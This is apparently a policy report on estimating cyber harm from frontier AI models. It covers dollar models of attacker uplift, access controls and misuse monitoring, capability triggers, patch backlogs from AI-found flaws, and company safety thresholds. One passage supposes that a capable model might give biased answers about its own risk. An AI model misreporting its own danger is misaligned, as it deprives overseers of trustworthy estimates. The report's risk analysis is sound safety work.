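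(0.4 × 0.9) ÷ (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 75%.

As the probability of expert quality rises, the chance that an employee opens the email also rises, to about 12%. If every employer then installed a strong filter, that chance would fall to 8%. Analysts can also use the network to reason from an outcome back to its cause. If they had no test result but learned that an employee had opened a malicious email, the same rule would raise the probability of expert quality from 40% to 71%.

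This makes it easy to add evidence about both attack and defense. Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment in which people clicked on 54% of phishing messages from an automated AI system, about the same rate as for messages from human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. In the same research, Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of phishing messages with no false alarms. The click rate would raise the estimate of message quality, and the detection rate would raise the estimate of how well filters could work.

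The hard part is finding figures like the 90% and 20% in the example. The Berkeley team acknowledges that there is no standard method for turning a test result into such probabilities. The tables also grow quickly, since a node with ten yes-or-no influences needs 1,024 rows. Because the arrows can't form a loop, a basic network can't show attackers adapting to a new filter and defenders then responding.

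### A dollar figure for Mythos Preview

Anterola and colleagues calculate the expected harm from Mythos Preview in dollars. They divide attackers into five tiers, from low-skilled criminals who attack in bulk to leading states, and split the $500 billion baseline between two types of attack in each tier. They then estimate how many more attacks people would attempt if the model were public.

| Tier | Types of attack | Yearly harm without AI | Added by public access |
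|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stolen logins, common malware | $120 billion | $26.4 billion |
| 2 | Email fraud against businesses, ransomware against small firms | $140 billion | $23.25 billion |
| 3 | Ransomware and data theft at large firms | $150 billion | $18 billion |
| 4 | Zero-day attacks on hardened targets, attacks through suppliers | $60 billion | $0.24 billion |
| 5 | Attacks on critical infrastructure and whole nations | $30 billion | $0.01 billion |
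| Total | | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

Stolen logins are the largest item in the estimate. The calculation assumes 80 million attempts a year without AI and 20% more with it, which makes 16 million extra attempts. If 12% of these succeed and each success costs $10,000, the added harm is $19.2 billion a year.

Only one input about AI, the 60% success rate in the third tier, comes directly from a test. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step range, in 6 of 10 runs. Anterola and colleagues themselves chose the other success rates and all the increases in attempts. They also adjusted the ten baseline figures until they added up to $500 billion, so the large share of harm from low-skilled attackers is an assumption.

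The range result has little effect on the total. For an AI model that never completes the range, the same calculation still gives $49.9 billion of added harm, about 50 times the $1 billion limit. Completing it six times raises the total by only 36%, to roughly $68 billion. If AI models with no completions are already public, releasing one like Mythos Preview adds only the difference, roughly $18 billion.

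### How far restrictions must cut exposure

To keep the added harm under $1 billion a year, restrictions must reduce exposure to about 1.5% (1 ÷ 67.9) of its level under public access. A reader who sees only the 1.5% target can divide $1 billion by it to recover the assumption that public access would add roughly $67 billion in harm a year.

The target for exposure depends on the baseline cost of cybercrime, for which Lukosiute and colleagues give a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Exposure has to fall to about 7% at the low end of that range and to about 0.7% at the high end.

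Anterola and colleagues then assume an exposure factor for each release condition and tier.

| Release condition | Assumed exposure factor | Added yearly harm |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public service | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public service with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Trusted access | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

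The factor for trusted access varies widely because identity checks stop some attackers much better than others. A low-skilled criminal will rarely pass, but a government can set up a convincing company, so the factor is 0.001 for the first tier and 0.09 for the fifth. Weighted by harm, the factors average about 0.5%, below the 1.5% target. But nobody measured them, and if the true factors were a little over three times as high, trusted access would miss the target too.

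To get each factor, the modeler multiplies the share of attackers who get access by the share of the AI model's ability they can use, the speed at which they can use it, and the chance that monitoring misses them. The modeler then adds an amount for leaks, such as theft of the weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of attackers get access, can use 80% of the ability, work at half speed and escape detection half the time. The product is 2%, and adding 0.5% for leaks makes 2.5%. A trusted access program that turns away nine attackers in ten would still add $1.7 billion a year in expected harm.

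### The proposed triggers

A capability threshold, or trigger, needs a test that outsiders can repeat. Anterola and colleagues looked for a test that current models haven't mastered, that independent researchers have checked, and that measures something close to a real attack. They chose The Last Ones, with a fixed budget of 100 million tokens.

Their lowest trigger is any completion rate reliably above zero. The lower end of the confidence interval must be above zero, so that one lucky run doesn't decide the result. They chose zero because no model released before 2026 had completed the range, and because a developer would find zero harder to dispute than a cutoff of, say, 5%.

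This safeguard doesn't work as intended. With the exact interval the proposal specifies, a single success always puts the lower end above zero. One completion in ten runs gives about 0.25%. The trigger is therefore the same as "at least one completion," and Kimi K3, with 1 in 10, would meet it. Whether a model meets the trigger also depends heavily on the number of runs. A model that truly succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of meeting it in 10 runs and a 95% chance in 60, so a developer who wanted to avoid it would run fewer, although the proposal does require testers to fix the number in advance. It would be better to require the lower end to exceed a figure such as 5%, which 3 completions in 10 would meet and 2 in 10 would not, although the developer could then dispute the 5%.

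The higher triggers concern finding vulnerabilities without human help and then carrying out whole intrusions against hardened targets. Anterola and colleagues keep these two abilities separate because an AI model can improve at one faster than the other. To test discovery, they suggest CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks based on real vulnerabilities, but they don't set a pass mark. TitanCA, a system of AI agents, had already found 203 confirmed zero-days in open-source software. They count this as passing the discovery level for that kind of target, but not the intrusion level.

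Anterola and colleagues say the lowest trigger would stand even if the dollar estimate of harm changed, because completing a whole attack is a real change in ability. That is a reasonable basis for closer scrutiny. But in the calculation, nearly $50 billion of added harm falls below that trigger, mostly from phishing and simple malware. Anyone who believes the calculation should want a second trigger for help with phishing and fraud.

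### Gains to existing criminals

The $67.9 billion figure includes only harm from the extra attempts that AI makes possible. It leaves out the added harm from criminals who would have attacked anyway and now succeed more often. In the invented ransomware case, counting only the 6,000 extra attempts would give $540 million of added harm, less than half of the true $1.14 billion.

The omission is just as large in the real calculation. If existing attackers in the first three tiers reached the same success rates as the new ones, the total would rise by $96.5 billion to about $164 billion, and the exposure target would fall from 1.5% to 0.6%. Experienced criminals might gain less than this, since they already know what they are doing. But they would probably gain something, and the invented case shows how quickly a small improvement adds up over many attempts.

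The third tier's 60% success rate, by contrast, is too high because the range has no defenders. Anterola and colleagues also calculated a rate of 8.4% by multiplying estimates for each step of an attack, taken from the SaferAI team's model of ransomware against small firms. They treat the sevenfold gap as unresolved and keep the 60%. Using 8.4% instead would lower the third tier's expected harm from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion and the total to $52.4 billion.

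### Steps that succeed together

The 8.4% may itself be wrong, because multiplying steps requires estimating the chance that each step succeeds given that the earlier ones did, and people find this hard. Suppose an attack has five steps, and half of all targets are careless and half are careful. Each step works 90% of the time against a careless target and 10% of the time against a careful one. An expert who considers each step separately will say 50%, and five such steps multiply to about 3%. The true success rate is almost 30%, because an attacker who gets past the first step has probably found a careless target and will probably get past the other steps.

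An AI model's ability has a similar effect, since a model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. The SaferAI team partly addresses this by asking experts to estimate each step for a given benchmark score, assuming the previous step succeeded. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that they ignore these links between steps.

Modeling every link between parameters isn't practical. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 22 experts, notes that a model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be linked, while one with ten parameters has 45. Each link needs its own estimate, and when the data are poor, a more detailed model may look more accurate without being so. Jackson and colleagues consider the usual assumption that parameters are independent rarely justified, but they see this as a reason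 to use fewer parameters.

### A yearly total and a single incident

The $1 billion limit comes from California's AI law, which applies it to the damage from a single incident. The $67.9 billion is a yearly total, mostly from millions of small crimes. Anterola and colleagues say they use the legal figure only as a reference point, but accounting for this difference could reverse the verdict.

In the tables, only the two fifth-tier attacks cost more than $1 billion on average. Public access to Mythos Preview would add about 1.4 attempts at these a year, and nearly all would fail. About 0.0026 a year would be expected to succeed, or one every 380 years. The model's expected yearly harm is therefore 68 times a limit of $1 billion, even though it would very rarely cause an incident of the kind the law describes. Attacks through suppliers would make such incidents somewhat more frequent. Public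 access would add about one successful supplier attack every three years, at an average cost of $500 million, and some of these could exceed $1 billion.

The estimate for large attacks may be much too low. The top two tiers together add $0.25 billion a year, but Halstead and Righetti estimate the added harm from worms alone at $1 billion to $10 billion, for an open-weight model that may be somewhat more capable. The SaferAI team notes a related weakness in its own method, which relies on experts' estimates of averages and so may miss rare, extreme losses.

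It is still sensible to limit the yearly total, but a government that wants to do so should choose an amount for that purpose and write it into law. It should not borrow the $1 billion figure from a rule about disasters, because nobody chose that amount as a yearly limit.

### Defenders and other omissions

Neither dollar model includes what defenders gain from AI. The SaferAI team left defenses out because it expected attackers to adopt AI faster. Anterola and colleagues calculate how much defensive AI could reduce the added harm in the first two tiers, where they think it is most mature. Preventing half of that harm would lower the total to $43.1 billion, and preventing all of it would leave about $18 billion, mainly from the third tier, whose 60% figure is doubtful. Defensive gains alone would have to offset more than 98% of the added harm to bring public access under $1 billion, but much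 smaller gains could matter in a net-benefit calculation.

The workshop paper also points out that a risk model describes one moment, while attackers and defenders change their methods from month to month. Such a model covers only the attacks its builders thought of, so Jackson and colleagues suggest that many of these estimates are lower bounds. Anterola and colleagues call their estimate an upper bound because it ignores defenders, but it also ignores the gains of existing criminals, so it could be too high or too low.

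No one can yet check these estimates against outcomes the way an insurer checks a flood model against flood records. Simulated experts make this worse, because they are built from the same kind of AI whose danger they are estimating, and a more capable model might give biased answers about its own risk. Agreement between simulated and human experts supports the estimates only if the human experts are accurate, and no data show that they are.

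### Why publish a rough number

The SaferAI team responds to such criticism that published numbers, unlike purely qualitative judgments, let experts find where they disagree and improve the estimates together. The calibration for Mythos Preview supports this argument. Readers can identify the missing gains to existing criminals, the sevenfold gap in success rates and the mismatch with the law only because Anterola and colleagues published their tables instead of just writing that public access would be "severely harmful."

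The reply works only if someone makes the corrections. A figure such as $67.9 billion looks more precise than it is, and people may repeat it without the tables. A developer can also adjust a few parameters until the total falls below the limit, which is harder to spot in a model with fifty parameters than in one with five.

Some conclusions hold despite large errors in the estimates. Public access would add less than $1 billion a year only if the estimate were 68 times too high, with cybercrime rising 0.2% instead of the calculated 13.6%. Such an error is possible, given how few of the inputs anyone has measured, but it is much larger than any of the corrections above. The conclusion about trusted access is far less certain, because an error of a little over three times would change it.

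Jackson and colleagues recommend building several rough models on different assumptions, as weather forecasters do, and comparing the results. Two models may produce different estimates of the total damage, but if the same safeguard prevents most of it in both, that may be enough to make a decision. The agreement has to come from separate evidence, because any model built on the assumption that trusted access is safer than public access will rank it as safer. To test the ranking, researchers would have to measure the exposure factors, for instance by recording how often identity checks admit people with false papers and how often monitoring misses misuse planted as a test.

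## What defenders gain and when it outweighs the harm

The dollar models described so far leave out most of what defenders do with AI. Counting the flaws an AI model finds is a poor way to measure what they leave out, because finding a flaw makes nobody safer until the software's maintainers fix it and the people who run the software install the fix.

### From a discovered flaw to a safer computer

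Fixing a software flaw takes five steps. Someone discovers the flaw, and someone confirms that it is real and judges how serious it is. The finder then discloses it privately to the maintainers, who write and publish a patch, and everyone who uses the software has to install it. AI has sped up discovery far more than any of the other steps.

In November 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security professionals. Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (2026) reports that the company's researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. They also built working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them new, in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. Each exploit could give full control of a machine to someone who already has an ordinary account on it, so an outsider would still need another way in. OpenAI's *A thousand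 fewer paths to root* puts the cost of the Linux run at $1.2 million, which is about $1,300 per flaw. The run covered only about 7% of the kernel's code, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI обнаружили 948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux* (2026), so many more flaws probably remain.

Anthropic reported in May that about 50 partners in Project Glasswing, its trusted-access program, had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in a month. Outsiders can't check how many of these have been fixed. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco patch their own software quietly and that outsiders can measure only Anthropic's work on open-source software.

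For that work, Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) tracks the status of the flaws. A post on Openwall's security mailing list (2026) preserves some of the figures from May.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws. The true backlog is probably smaller. Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers publish without an announcement, and it sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, so some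 may be false alarms.

In May, Anthropic said serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. At that point, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported, so the average presumably excludes those still unpatched.

We don't know how many of the 629 fixes are running on the machines that need them, because the dashboard doesn't report installations. Anthropic warns that a published patch may not be widely installed.

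### False alarms and real bugs that hardly matter

The security firms that check Claude's findings for Anthropic had reviewed 6,376 of them by November and confirmed 94.2% as real. This rate somewhat overstates how much the findings help defenders, because it includes duplicates and flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). Reporting a flaw a second time protects nobody, even if the flaw is real. The firms had also reviewed only a sixth of the candidates, prioritizing those that looked most serious, so the rate for the rest could be quite different.

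VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much more critical. VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, looked at 34 published reports to curl, a widely used free tool for transferring data. The curl maintainers had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity, and not yet assessed the other nine. These reports came from a newer Anthropic service that leaves more of the checking to maintainers, so they don't contradict the 94.2% figure, but they suggest that the outside firms had been saving maintainers a lot of work.

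VulnCheck also counts fewer fixes than the dashboard (217 rather than 629) because it uses the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of findings. Both numbers exclude the partners' fixes to their own products, so neither measures what Glasswing as a whole has achieved.

Models' severity ratings also differ from maintainers'. Garrity (2026) found in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that, among findings both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. A volunteer with limited time therefore can't rely on the model's ratings to choose which report to read first.

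Developers can filter out many false alarms before a maintainer sees them. In the Linux run, OpenAI's system proposed 2,308 flaws and reproduced 1,724 of them, so about a quarter failed this check. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a program in which engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits check every report by hand, remove duplicates, and write patches to suit each project. This shifts some of the work from volunteers to paid staff.

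### The people who write the fixes

The volume of reports remains a problem even when their quality improves. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that security reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, or more than one a day. He also wrote that their quality was "way higher than ever before." Stenberg's wife had begun to worry about his working hours. If checking a long report takes three hours, one a day takes 21 hours a week before anyone writes a fix.

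The curl team responded by refusing all vulnerability reports in July 2026, a break that Stenberg announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026). He later called it possibly the project's best decision in a long while in *What the bliss taught us* (2026). The OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, followed with a pause of almost three weeks in September and October. Gascón reports in *Newsletter #017* (2026) that no emergency came up during that pause and that unpaid volunteers do most of the security work on JavaScript software.

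Two quiet breaks are weak evidence that pausing is safe, since attackers who find a flaw in July don't wait until August to use it. Stenberg explains in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) that in October, curl moved a release up by a few weeks because of one significant flaw and fixed 21 others in the same release. But closing for a month is better for a project than losing its only experts to exhaustion.

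Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. Its policy, *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, now commits it to pacing them to what maintainers can handle. In August, Anthropic also set up a $35 million fund for open-source security, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Money can quickly pay for more reviewers, but training someone to know a project well enough to change it safely takes longer. *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026), from the open-source security foundation OpenSSF, therefore treats fixes as "only the beginning" and calls for sustained investment.

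### How finding flaws can raise risk for a time

A researcher who finds a flaw and tells only the maintainer doesn't make the software more dangerous, because the flaw was already there. The danger grows when knowledge of flaws, or the ability to find them, spreads faster than the fixes.

Patches spread this knowledge, as the GLM-5.3 test on Firefox showed, so a month with five times as many patches gives attackers more to learn from and administrators more to install. Clues can also leak before a patch is released. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can build exploits from public hints about a flaw, so keeping the details secret until a release protects users less than it used to.

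By convention, a finder publishes the details of a flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner. The deadline pressures slow companies to fix the flaw, and the delay after a patch gives users time to update. But if users take 90 days on average to install a patch, about 60% of them will still be exposed 45 days after its release. A longer delay would give them more time, but it would also reduce the pressure on companies and wouldn't stop attackers who find the flaw by studying the patch.

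A backlog can also leave a serious report waiting behind twenty trivial ones, and a list of thousands of unfixed flaws would be valuable to a thief. Anthropic's ledger therefore shows only a digital fingerprint of each unreported finding, which lets outsiders confirm later that the details haven't changed. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. His complaint about the evidence is fair, but publishing the details in June would have helped attackers.

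Anthropic agrees that a period of rapid discovery and slow patching "presents new risks." But VulnCheck tracked 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had so far exploited only two. Most of the flaws may have been of little use to criminals, or the patches may have come in time. The count also leaves out any attacks that nobody noticed.

### Why the balance can shift as both sides invest

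Scholars of war call the relative ease of attacking and defending the "offense-defense balance." In 2019, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe examined how this balance changes when both sides invest more, including in cybersecurity. According to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), they found that extra investment tends to help attackers when overall investment is low and defenders when it is high.

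A small model with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and attackers and defenders each find any given flaw with probability x, independently of each other. Defenders fix a share f of the flaws they find. Attackers can use a flaw if they find it and defenders haven't fixed it, which has probability x(1 − fx). The chance that they have at least one usable flaw is

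1 − (1 − x(1 − fx))¹⁰.

| Share of flaws each side finds (x) | Attackers' chance if defenders fix everything they find | Attackers' chance if defenders fix half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | 63% |
| 50% | 94% | 99% |
| 90% | 61% | 99.9% |
| 99% | 9% | 99.9% |

When attackers and defenders both find few flaws, better search tools mostly help attackers, because defenders have usually missed whatever attackers find. As both sides get closer to finding every flaw, defenders can fix most of what attackers find before it is used. But if defenders fix half or less of the flaws they find, more searching by both sides never lowers attackers' chance of finding an unfixed one. Maintainers have so far patched 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported. If that share stays this low, better search tools will keep helping attackers more than defenders.

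It is probably too pessimistic to assume that attackers and defenders search for flaws independently. If they use similar models, they will tend to find the same flaws, so each fix will be more likely to remove one that an attacker would have used.

More investment doesn't always favor defense in the end. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that Garfinkel and Dafoe found large differences between technologies, with missiles likely to favor the attacker. Software has an advantage over many physical defenses because its makers can change it after an enemy learns how it works. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) describes a version of this argument from the legal scholar Peter Swire, who holds that publishing code helps defenders more than hackers because flaws are hard to keep secret anyway and public knowledge of them prompts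 programmers to fix them. An army gains much less from publishing a map of its minefields. AI strengthens Swire's first reason by making flaws even harder to keep secret, but his second reason holds only if programmers have time to fix them.

Recent work on AI has mostly stopped trying to decide whether it favors attackers or defenders overall. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* stresses that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result matters in practice only if companies invest in defense, and many are slow to do so. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* points out that "offense-defense balance" can refer to how often people attack, how much damage they do or how difficult attacks are. These can move in opposite directions, for instance if fraud becomes more common while destructive worms become rarer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves open whether defensive AI brings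 a net benefit.

### Advantages on each side

Defenders can test software before they release it, when attackers usually don't have access to it. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. A flaw that a company removes before release doesn't harm users and needs no separate patch.

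Defenders also own the systems, so they can read private source code, record network activity, and disconnect a machine that behaves oddly. They can act quickly when they don't have to persuade anyone else. In three weeks, business customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic scanning tool, used a generally available model to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities, mostly in their own code. That is more than three times as many patches as open-source maintainers had made in response to Anthropic's reports by November.

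One fix can also stop several attackers. Two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest in which researchers break into popular software for prizes, Mozilla patched a Firefox flaw that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had helped find. Five of the six Firefox entries then withdrew, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The teams' reasons aren't public, but the timing suggests that several had been relying on that flaw.

To keep attackers out of a network, defenders usually have to close every hole, while attackers need only one. But defenders can still stop an attack by blocking any later step, so AI-assisted monitoring could help even an organization that can't patch everything. At one Glasswing partner bank, Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer that didn't involve a software flaw.

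Old equipment is a stronger reason to think AI favors attackers. Some makers go out of business or stop issuing patches, and some owners don't know that a device needs one. A hospital may be unable to update a scanner without the manufacturer's approval. Criminals attacked Synology storage devices two years after a patch came out. An attacker can use AI to search for such machines everywhere, while a clinic with no security staff gains little from AI because it has nobody to run it. AI therefore helps defenders most with software that has paid maintainers and automatic updates, and least with neglected devices.

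### A model of the head start

A developer can try to give defenders an advantage by letting them use a model before everyone else. How much this helps depends on how fast patches reach users. Suppose that patches for all the relevant flaws are ready on the first day and that each remaining unpatched device has the same chance of being updated on any given day. If the average delay is 90 days, the share still exposed after T days is

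e^(−T/90).

If a fifth of devices never receive a patch, the share becomes 0.2 + 0.8e^(−T/90).

| Head start | Still exposed if everyone eventually patches | Still exposed if 20% never patch |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 72% | 77% |
| 120 days | 26% | 41% |
| 180 days | 14% | 31% |
| 365 days | 2% | 21% |

In the first case, a longer head start eventually protects almost everyone. In the second, exposure can't fall below 20% no matter how long the developer waits, unless the owners of those devices replace them, disconnect them or put some other protection in front of them.

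Assuming that patches exist on the first day is optimistic. If defenders spend the first 60 days of a 120-day head start finding flaws and writing patches, users have only 60 days to install them, and 51% of devices are still exposed at the end. Defenders will also miss some flaws. If they find 80% of the flaws attackers would use, patches are ready at once, and a fifth of devices never get them, the 120-day head start still leaves 53% of the original exposure.

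Popular software with automatic updates is patched much faster. If 90% of its users install a patch within 90 days, the same kind of curve implies an average delay of about 39 days, with only 5% of users still exposed after 120 days. A developer who uses one average for both browsers and factory controllers will therefore wait too long for browsers and not long enough for controllers.

Waiting also keeps the model from honest users outside the early group. Suppose, with invented figures, that attackers with the model would do $20 million of damage a day if every device were exposed, and proportionally less as patches spread. Suppose also that each day of waiting costs the excluded defenders $5 million. The developer should wait until only a quarter of devices are exposed, because after that another day would cost more than it saved. This takes about 125 days if everyone eventually patches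 and 250 days if a fifth never do. If 30% never patch, the damage never falls below $6 million a day, so release is never justified on these figures.

The developer may not be able to wait that long. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it expected another company to need six to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber abilities. Axios reported that OpenAI was already close by early May. Neither company had given the general public unrestricted access to these abilities, so attackers had not necessarily caught up in a month. But OpenAI's progress suggests that a developer shouldn't plan a head start around its own estimate of how far behind its rivals are.

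### Putting gains and losses on one scale

To weigh OpenAI's 948 Linux flaws against a billion dollars of ransomware damage, an analyst has to convert fixes into dollars. That requires estimating how likely attackers would have been to exploit each flaw if it hadn't been fixed, and how much damage they would have done. If attackers would have exploited the 629 flaws that maintainers have patched at the rate VulnCheck observed, two in 442, the patches prevented attacks on about three of them. If attacks on each would have caused $100 million in damage, the benefit is roughly $300 million.

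This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Attackers might have used more of the flaws if nobody had fixed them, and fixing one flaw that a worm could exploit could prevent more harm than fixing all the others combined. Still, the estimate is more informative than the number of flaws found, which mainly measures how hard people have searched.

An analyst who counts only marginal risk should also count only marginal benefit, leaving out what defenders could already do with existing models. GPT-5.6 Sol had produced 166 Linux exploits with the same research setup, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026). Only about 780 of GPT-6 Cyber's 948 exploits should therefore count as a gain, and only once they lead to installed patches. By early November, OpenAI had sent the Linux developers 304 critical findings with suggested fixes.

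The period over which a release is judged matters because attacks can begin within days, while the benefits of safer software build up over years. Suppose a public release adds $3 billion of harm in its first year and saves defenders $2 billion. In each later year, with most systems patched, it adds $1 billion of harm and saves $2.5 billion. The release then has a net loss of $1 billion after one year but a net gain of $2 billion after three.

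The gains and losses may also fall on different people. A cloud company that patches in a week may benefit starting in the first month, while a clinic with an old scanner may lose every year. A national total would show a long-run gain even if the clinic never had one. An analyst should therefore calculate the net gain or loss separately for groups that patch at different speeds before calculating a total.

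The long-run gain also depends on the bad first year happening only once. OpenAI produced its 166 exploits with GPT-5.6 Sol in July and its 948 with GPT-6 Cyber by early November. With an average patching delay of 90 days, about a quarter of devices would still lack the July fixes when the November flaws arrived. If each new model finds more flaws before users have patched the previous ones, the first year's losses could recur every year.

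Discovery will give defenders a more lasting advantage if software starts to run out of serious flaws. Researchers could watch for this by recording how many of the flaws a new model finds had already been reported or fixed. In the Linux run, 360 of the 948 flaws, or 38%, were already known. A rising share of known flaws and a falling number of new ones would suggest that fewer remain. For now, models are still finding many new flaws. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 in Firefox only months after Mozilla had fixed 271.

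## The limits written by developers and governments

Once a developer has estimated how much harm a release would cause and prevent, it has to compare the result with limits that it or a government has set. Companies mostly set capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do, not how much damage is tolerable. California and New York define the danger by the number of deaths and the dollar value of damage, but they leave each company to judge how close its own models come to those levels.

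### Where the companies draw the line

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reprints the cyber thresholds that the Forum's members had in January 2026. The table summarizes those of five companies. Anthropic has since dropped the threshold listed for it.

| Company and level | Attacker | Target | What the model must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
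| OpenAI, High | Not specified | Reasonably hardened targets, or flaws useful in real operations | Remove bottlenecks to larger operations, for example by automating whole attacks or the discovery and use of flaws |
| OpenAI, Critical | None needed, or someone who only sets a goal | Many hardened critical systems | Develop zero-day exploits without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack |
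| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Not specified | Not specified | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | Not specified | A company network with best-practice protection | Break in and take over automatically |
| Meta, Cyber 2 | Not specified | Popular, well-secured software | Find and exploit critical zero-days before defenders can patch them |
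| Meta, Cyber 3 | Not specified | Individuals and companies | Cause widespread economic damage through fraud and scams |
| Microsoft, High | Low to medium skill | Includes critical infrastructure | Give meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks |
| Microsoft, Critical | Low skill, or experts with ample resources | Major vulnerabilities, or hardened targets | Give low-skilled people meaningful help exploiting flaws, or let experts attack in new ways |
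| Amazon | Moderate skill | New, high-value vulnerabilities | Give material help finding flaws and automate their exploitation |

The Forum finds that most of the companies' frameworks share two concerns: models that let people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and models that carry out whole attacks by themselves. But the companies set different thresholds. In 2025, a criminal with limited skill used an AI agent to extort 17 organizations. That case might cross OpenAI's High threshold if the victims' networks were "reasonably hardened." It would not cross Amazon's threshold unless the agent had found new vulnerabilities, or Meta's first threshold unless the victims had followed best practice. For Microsoft, the answer depends on whether data theft and extortion are "highly disruptive."

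Only Amazon explicitly states a baseline, which is other publicly available research or tools. Anterola and colleagues read Google DeepMind's threshold as a comparison with a world without generative AI. Amazon's baseline changes as new tools become public. After Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.3, a new Amazon model could give more help before it counted as uplift, even though Amazon hadn't changed its wording.

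The companies also respond differently when a model reaches a risk threshold. OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing a model that reaches High, and also during development if it reaches Critical. Under Meta's framework, the company doesn't release a model that would significantly help someone toward one of the three outcomes, and stops developing a model that would uniquely enable one. Google DeepMind requires a governance body to approve a safety case, a written argument that the risk is acceptable, before general release. Amazon promises not to deploy a model that reaches its threshold without appropriate safeguards, and Microsoft promises to pause if it can't reduce a risk enough. None of the companies states in advance how many attackers its safeguards have to stop.

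Other developers have similar policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, finds capability thresholds in the policies of nine companies, including xAI, Magic and G42. xAI and Magic rely more heavily on benchmark scores. Outsiders can check a score more easily than a phrase like "severe scale," but benchmarks become outdated quickly, as Cybench did.

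### OpenAI's second framework

In May 2026 OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document on how it meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. The framework has three cyber tiers. Tier 1 covers help that attackers could get from public sources, or technical help with known methods. Tier 2 largely repeats the High threshold, and Tier 3 repeats Critical almost word for word. OpenAI calls the tiers measurable, but none of their definitions contains a number.

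Under this framework, OpenAI won't deploy a model if the risk remaining after safeguards exceeds acceptable levels. It decides what is acceptable by a "holistic judgment" of the evidence, with safety margins it doesn't quantify. Two of its other rules are more useful. OpenAI treats the result of any single test as a lower bound on a model's ability, since better tools may get more out of the same model. It also records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk might no longer be valid. If it published those conditions with each release, outsiders would know what evidence should make it reconsider.

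OpenAI's two frameworks address very different amounts of harm. The newer one includes the risk that a model contributes to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which contains the High and Critical thresholds, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Even the $67.9 billion a year that Anterola and colleagues calculated for public access to Mythos Preview would fall short of that. OpenAI's promise to minimize the risk of severe harm therefore commits it to very little on ransomware at clinics.

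### Vague words and everyday crime

Jackson and colleagues, the Berkeley researchers who proposed Bayesian networks for cyber risk, criticize company thresholds for vague wording, yes-or-no cut-offs, a frequent lack of baselines, and too little attention to common attacks.

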